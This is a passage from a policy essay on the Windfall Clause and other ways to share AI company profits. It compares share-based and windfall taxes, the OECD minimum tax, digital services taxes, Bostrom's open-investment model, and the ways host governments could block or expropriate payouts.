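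O'Keefe and colleagues noted that, besides spreading control over AI, a fund of this kind would affect companies from the start, so they would get used to it. Their doubts were mostly about how a fund would get the shares. Buying large stakes would be extremely expensive, and impossible at Alphabet because of its share structure. A fund with stakes in several rivals might also violate antitrust law. They expected that a government that simply took the shares would face intense opposition and a claim for compensation under the US Constitution. Sanders's bill addresses several of these doubts. The Treasury pays nothing, the duty to issue shares overrides the company's charter, and the commission may not use its votes to coordinate competitors. The bill does not settle the question of compensation, because a court might well treat taking half a company differently from taking a quantity of oyster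 shells.

Casar's token tax, like the Clause, would respond automatically to economic change. Its rate would depend on the unemployment rate, whereas payments under the Clause depend on a single firm's profit. The tax could therefore help workers even if competition kept every AI company's profits low, in which case the Clause would pay nothing.

A windfall tax gets less attention. Ramzanali lists it 23rd of 34 options, just before public ownership, and does not recommend any option over the others. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) had already designed a tax on excess corporate profits in general. Lawmakers may have looked elsewhere because the companies that build the best-known models have low profits, so a tax on excess profits would currently raise nothing from them, although it would raise money from NVIDIA.

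Support for taxing AI now extends beyond the left. Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, opposes such taxes but finds interest in both parties. He quotes President Trump as wanting AI companies to give "something back to the public". CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* reports that Trump said in June he would meet the companies to discuss federal stakes. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed public wealth funds, though not Sanders's 50% tax. Endorsing a fund earns a company some of the goodwill that the Clause was supposed to bring, and the company pays nothing until a legislature acts.

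The 2020 premise therefore looks too pessimistic about politicians' willingness to tax AI, though not yet about their ability to do so. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republicans. Andrew Lautz, a tax policy analyst, told reporters that large AI profits could be a signal for policymakers to get involved. If Congress waits for that signal, it will be trying to tax the companies when they can best afford to lobby against it, which is what O'Keefe and colleagues feared. A tax paid in shares would avoid the wait, because the public would already own part of the companies when the profits arrived.

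In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel of Brookings complain that the debate has jumped to choosing a tax before settling what the tax is for. Leddy reports that they would rather reform capital taxation as a whole, because they expect a tax only on AI to slow its adoption and perhaps raise too little to help much with the national debt. These objections are persuasive against taxes on tokens or electricity, but they apply less to a windfall tax, which would take nothing until profits were enormous and, in the $5 trillion example, would raise more than the whole corporate tax does now.

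The other half of the 2020 premise, that national taxes would not distribute AI profits globally, has held up. The payments Sanders proposes would go to Americans, and the jobs Casar proposes would be in the United States.

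## Who benefits across borders, and what national security allows

O'Keefe and colleagues see the pledge's ability to pay people in any country as a primary advantage over a national tax. The $488 billion in the $5 trillion example would be about $60 a year for each person in the world. If the United States collected the same sum in tax and shared it only among Americans, each would get about $1,400.

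The firms most likely to earn a windfall are in countries that are already rich, so national taxes would mostly move money around within those countries. Other governments would have to tax these firms themselves, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect that many could not. Host countries could spend some of the revenue on foreign aid, but governments already tend to fund projects at home even when projects abroad would do more good for the same money.

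### Sixty dollars each, or $1,400

In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe defended global sharing with the "veil of ignorance" thought experiment. He argued that people who did not know whether they would be born in an industrial country would choose a more equal division of economic gains than today's.

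Someone behind the veil has about a 4% chance of being American, and a 4% chance of $1,400 is worth about the same as a guaranteed $60. The thought experiment therefore favors global sharing only if money does more good for people who have less of it, which is hard to doubt. Suppose every American has $50,000 a year, everyone in the poorest tenth of humanity has $1,000, and a given percentage rise in income is equally good for anyone. Then $60 raises a poor person's income by 6%, and $1,400 raises an American's by just under 3%. The poorest tenth has more than twice as many people as the United States, so their gain alone is about five times the whole gain from the national scheme. Spending the money on malaria prevention or deworming might do even more good, since O'Keefe and colleagues cite estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell that these do more good per dollar than cash.

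Voters in the host country can reply that they have the first claim because they bore the costs. They paid for basic research and trained the engineers, and many of them may lose their jobs to the firm's products. O'Keefe and colleagues accept part of this argument when they write that the public has heavily subsidised AI and should recoup some of its investment.

This is a good argument for giving the host country a share, but a weak one for giving it everything. The host country would still collect ordinary corporate tax, which in the example would exceed $1 trillion at the full federal rate. People elsewhere would be harmed too, including by the loss of low-wage manufacturing in poorer countries. Yelizarova's essay for the Windfall Trust, *The Missing Institution*, cites a PwC estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion would reach the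 Global South outside China.

### Keeping the money out of one state's hands

One of the three distributors O'Keefe and colleagues sketch, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to find and finance the most cost-effective projects. To stop any one state from capturing it, the fund would recruit managers from several countries and have them live in different countries. Managers would vote anonymously and could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own country or the one they live in. The fund could also cap what a single country receives, so that a government that corrupted one manager would gain little.

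Such a cap would need careful drafting to avoid penalizing populous countries. If no country could receive more than 5% of the money, India would get at most $24 billion, or about $17 per person, compared with a world average of $60. A cap on the amount per person would avoid this. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect people in richer countries to object if they receive nothing, and suggest guaranteeing every country a set amount, possibly proportional to its population.

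The second design, the Windfall Trust, would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. It could pay out the money or invest it for later generations. The Clause could spread the money over several trusts, cut off any that a government seized, and create new ones. The third design, the AI for Good Fund, would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. National governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives would hold the seats on its oversight board.

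The Future of Life Institute described the Windfall Trust's original aim as a fund in which everyone born on earth would hold a share, with payments starting among the most economically vulnerable. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* outlined an early plan and listed possible legal forms, including a Guernsey trust, a Singapore company and a waqf, an Islamic perpetual endowment. The plan allowed a year for a prototype and more than five years for anything sophisticated. The non-profit that now uses the name is not a trust that pays everyone. Its chief executive now leads work to help governments prepare for economic disruption, according to Bloomberg CityLab's *Adrian Brown*.

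Yelizarova's essay proposes a global dividend that would begin as an income floor for the poorest communities and expand as money came in. She compares two existing dividends. Alaska pays residents $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, but the state can cut the payment in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their entitlement.

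Yelizarova considers the original Windfall Clause "likely insufficient" because firms can shift, hide or reinvest profits and indefinitely delay reaching a threshold. She would add money from shares in AI companies, fees from businesses that automate much of their workforce, and taxes that governments route to an international fund. Most of these sources need states to cooperate.

### Taxing a foreign AI firm

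The nearest thing to a global corporate tax is the 15% minimum tax negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It applies to companies with revenues above €750 million. Suppose a firm books $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some deductions, the firm owes another 10%, or $1 billion. That country collects the money if it has a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If the home country doesn't collect it either, other countries where the firm operates can do so under the "undertaxed profits rule".

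Since January 2026 the last two rules have not applied to groups with an American parent, although these groups still owe domestic top-up taxes abroad (EY 2026). The United States is so far the only country whose companies qualify for this exemption, which also covers their profits at home, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The SbS Package and the Irony of Global Tax Cooperation*. If the firm in the $5 trillion example booked all its profit in the United States and paid 2.4%, the rate that Ramzanali cites for Microsoft, raising its tax to 15% would add about $630 billion. This figure is rough because the minimum-tax rules measure profit and tax differently, but it is more than the firm would owe under the Clause, and the exemption prevents other countries from collecting any of it.

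According to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025), the deal accepted by 147 countries and jurisdictions protects developing countries' first right to tax income generated within their borders. That right is worth little to a country whose people only buy AI services from a website abroad. The large receipts go to places where multinationals book profits. Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up tax next year (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026), which is about €900 per resident. Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls.

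The arrangement may change. Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* warns that other countries may seek the same relief. The participating countries will review the arrangement in 2029, according to the Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026).

A digital services tax reaches firms that sell from abroad, because it falls on revenue from local users. Britain introduced one in 2020 at 2%, so a company with $1 billion of covered British revenue owes about $20 million. It covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and a government would probably have to extend it to cover AI subscriptions. Countries with few paying customers would raise little. The United States also retaliates against such taxes. Canada dropped its own in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Law360's *Countries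 Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that governments have since asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy.

Poorer countries have put more hope in a United Nations tax convention that is still under negotiation. Existing treaties commonly stop a country from taxing a foreign company's profits unless the company has an office or other fixed base there. Some states want the convention to require its members to renegotiate such treaties, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. But the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and the convention could not change American treaties without American consent.

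| Route | Who could collect from a US firm | Who could collect from a Chinese firm | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum tax | Countries where it books low-taxed profit, if they have a domestic top-up tax | The same countries, and others under the two backup rules | Their treasuries |
| Digital services tax | Countries where it has users, at the risk of US retaliation | Countries where it has users | Their treasuries |
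| UN convention | Probably no one new while the US stays out | Members with a revised treaty, if China accepts one | Their treasuries |
| Open Global Investment | Its shareholders, through dividends | Its shareholders, if China admits foreign ones | Investors, and governments that tax them |
| Windfall Clause | The distributor, if the firm signs | The distributor, if the firm signs and China lets the money out | People worldwide |

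### Buying a share instead

The fourth row of the table comes from *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). Bostrom, who first suggested the Windfall Clause, proposes that companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including rivals. A single country might hold up to 20%. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but shares with extra votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

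Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of humanity that lives elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while for a project that all Americans owned equally it would be 0.96.

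That difference does little to show how the poor would fare. People without savings get no dividends under open investment, wherever they live, and a poor American would do better under the state project. Bostrom acknowledges that people in low-income countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them. But these buyers would need money, and the countries that most need a share of the profits have the least to invest. Bostrom's model works better as a way to give powerful people abroad a stake in the company's success than as a substitute for the Clause.

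### What a host government could stop

The safeguards in the 2020 designs protect money once it reaches the distributor, but the host government can intervene before then. It might well want to, because equal payments to everyone alive would send about $83 billion a year to people in China and $1.6 billion to people in North Korea, whose governments could tax or confiscate the money.

American companies already pay dividends to foreign shareholders, so sending money abroad is not in itself a problem, but sanctions can prevent it. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can block payments to particular countries, people and banks, and the orders typically apply "notwithstanding any contract" signed earlier. The act exempts donated food, clothing and medicine, but not cash. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court also let the president suspend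 American companies' lawsuits against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran.

Export controls show how far a government will go to keep AI from a rival, although they apply to technology and not to money. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. Chinese developers had been using such data centres outside China to access NVIDIA's chips without importing them. A government that restricts rented computing would be unlikely to let the AI for Good Fund run the best American models for Chinese ministries. The rule is weaker evidence about cash, because $60 is too little to train a model, though a lump sum to a Chinese state body could be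 enough.

The US government could also reduce the profits that fund payments under the Clause. Bostrom describes how it already controls defence contractors. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make a company put government orders first, in extreme cases at controlled prices. A committee that reviews foreign investment can block foreign buyers or limit their voting rights, which could matter if a signatory paid a foreign trust in shares. The government can also become a shareholder, as it did in 2025 when it took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel. A small stake would not cancel a contract, but a government with half the votes, as in Sanders's bill, could choose directors who want to renegotiate the contract.

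Nationalisation could defeat the Clause without breaching it. If the state bought the signatory's shares, the company would still be bound, at least until the legislature changed that. If the state took the AI systems and data centres instead, the signatory would have no more profits and would owe nothing further, except perhaps one large payment on its compensation, since O'Keefe and colleagues would count the proceeds of selling AI assets as profit. The distributor probably could not claim compensation itself. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government, which had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output during the First World War, owed nothing to a customer whose valuable contract the steelmaker could no longer fulfil.

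China has similar powers and uses some of them routinely. A Chinese firm must satisfy the country's capital controls before sending billions abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues find that Chinese law encourages corporate giving, but that some local governments steer it towards projects of state-approved organisations. A Chinese signatory might therefore come under pressure to spend its windfall at home.

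A contract cannot override government restrictions on payments, but it can plan for them. If a government blocked a payment, the money could go into escrow until the ban ended, and the Clause could forbid the firm to take it back. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would face fewer obstacles than the Windfall Trust because it can choose where to spend. For example, a host government would find it much harder to object to mosquito nets in Malawi than to bank transfers to North Korea.

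### Whether other countries would defend a signatory

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that global sharing would protect a firm from expropriation, since nationalising it "would likely draw the ire of other, non-host nations". They conclude only that the Clause could protect a firm outside its home country. This limit is sensible, because a foreign government that seized a signatory's local subsidiary would be taking money from everyone else. The argument is much weaker at home, where the firm's most valuable assets probably are.

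One reason is that the countries with most to lose have little leverage. Nigeria's share of an equal payout would be about $14 billion a year, enough to justify a diplomatic protest, but Nigeria can do little to the United States. Germany has more influence, but its $5 billion would be tiny relative to its economy. Foreign anger has mattered most when a powerful state had a concentrated interest. When Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, Britain, which owned about half of it, organised a boycott and later helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, but no outside power could do the same to the United States.

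Bostrom proposes ways to give foreigners more leverage. A company could place data centres in several countries, and those countries could seize them if the host government broke its promises. More drastically, several countries could hold cryptographic keys, and the company's data centres would shut down unless enough of those countries kept sending approval. The government that wrote the November chip rule seems unlikely to accept this. Bostrom also expects wealthy and influential shareholders at home to resist expropriation, which seems more realistic, but the Clause itself doesn't create such shareholders.

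Equal global sharing may make expropriation more attractive to voters in the firm's home country. Each American would receive $60 under the Clause. If the US government seized the firm, it could pay each of them $1,400 from the money meant for the distributor alone, or more than $14,000 from the full $5 trillion. Bostrom also thinks AGI companies may be easier targets than defence contractors, because they will employ few people for their size and the public may blame them for unemployment. A larger payment to the host country would give its voters more reason to leave the arrangement alone, but the extra money would come out of the share for people abroad.
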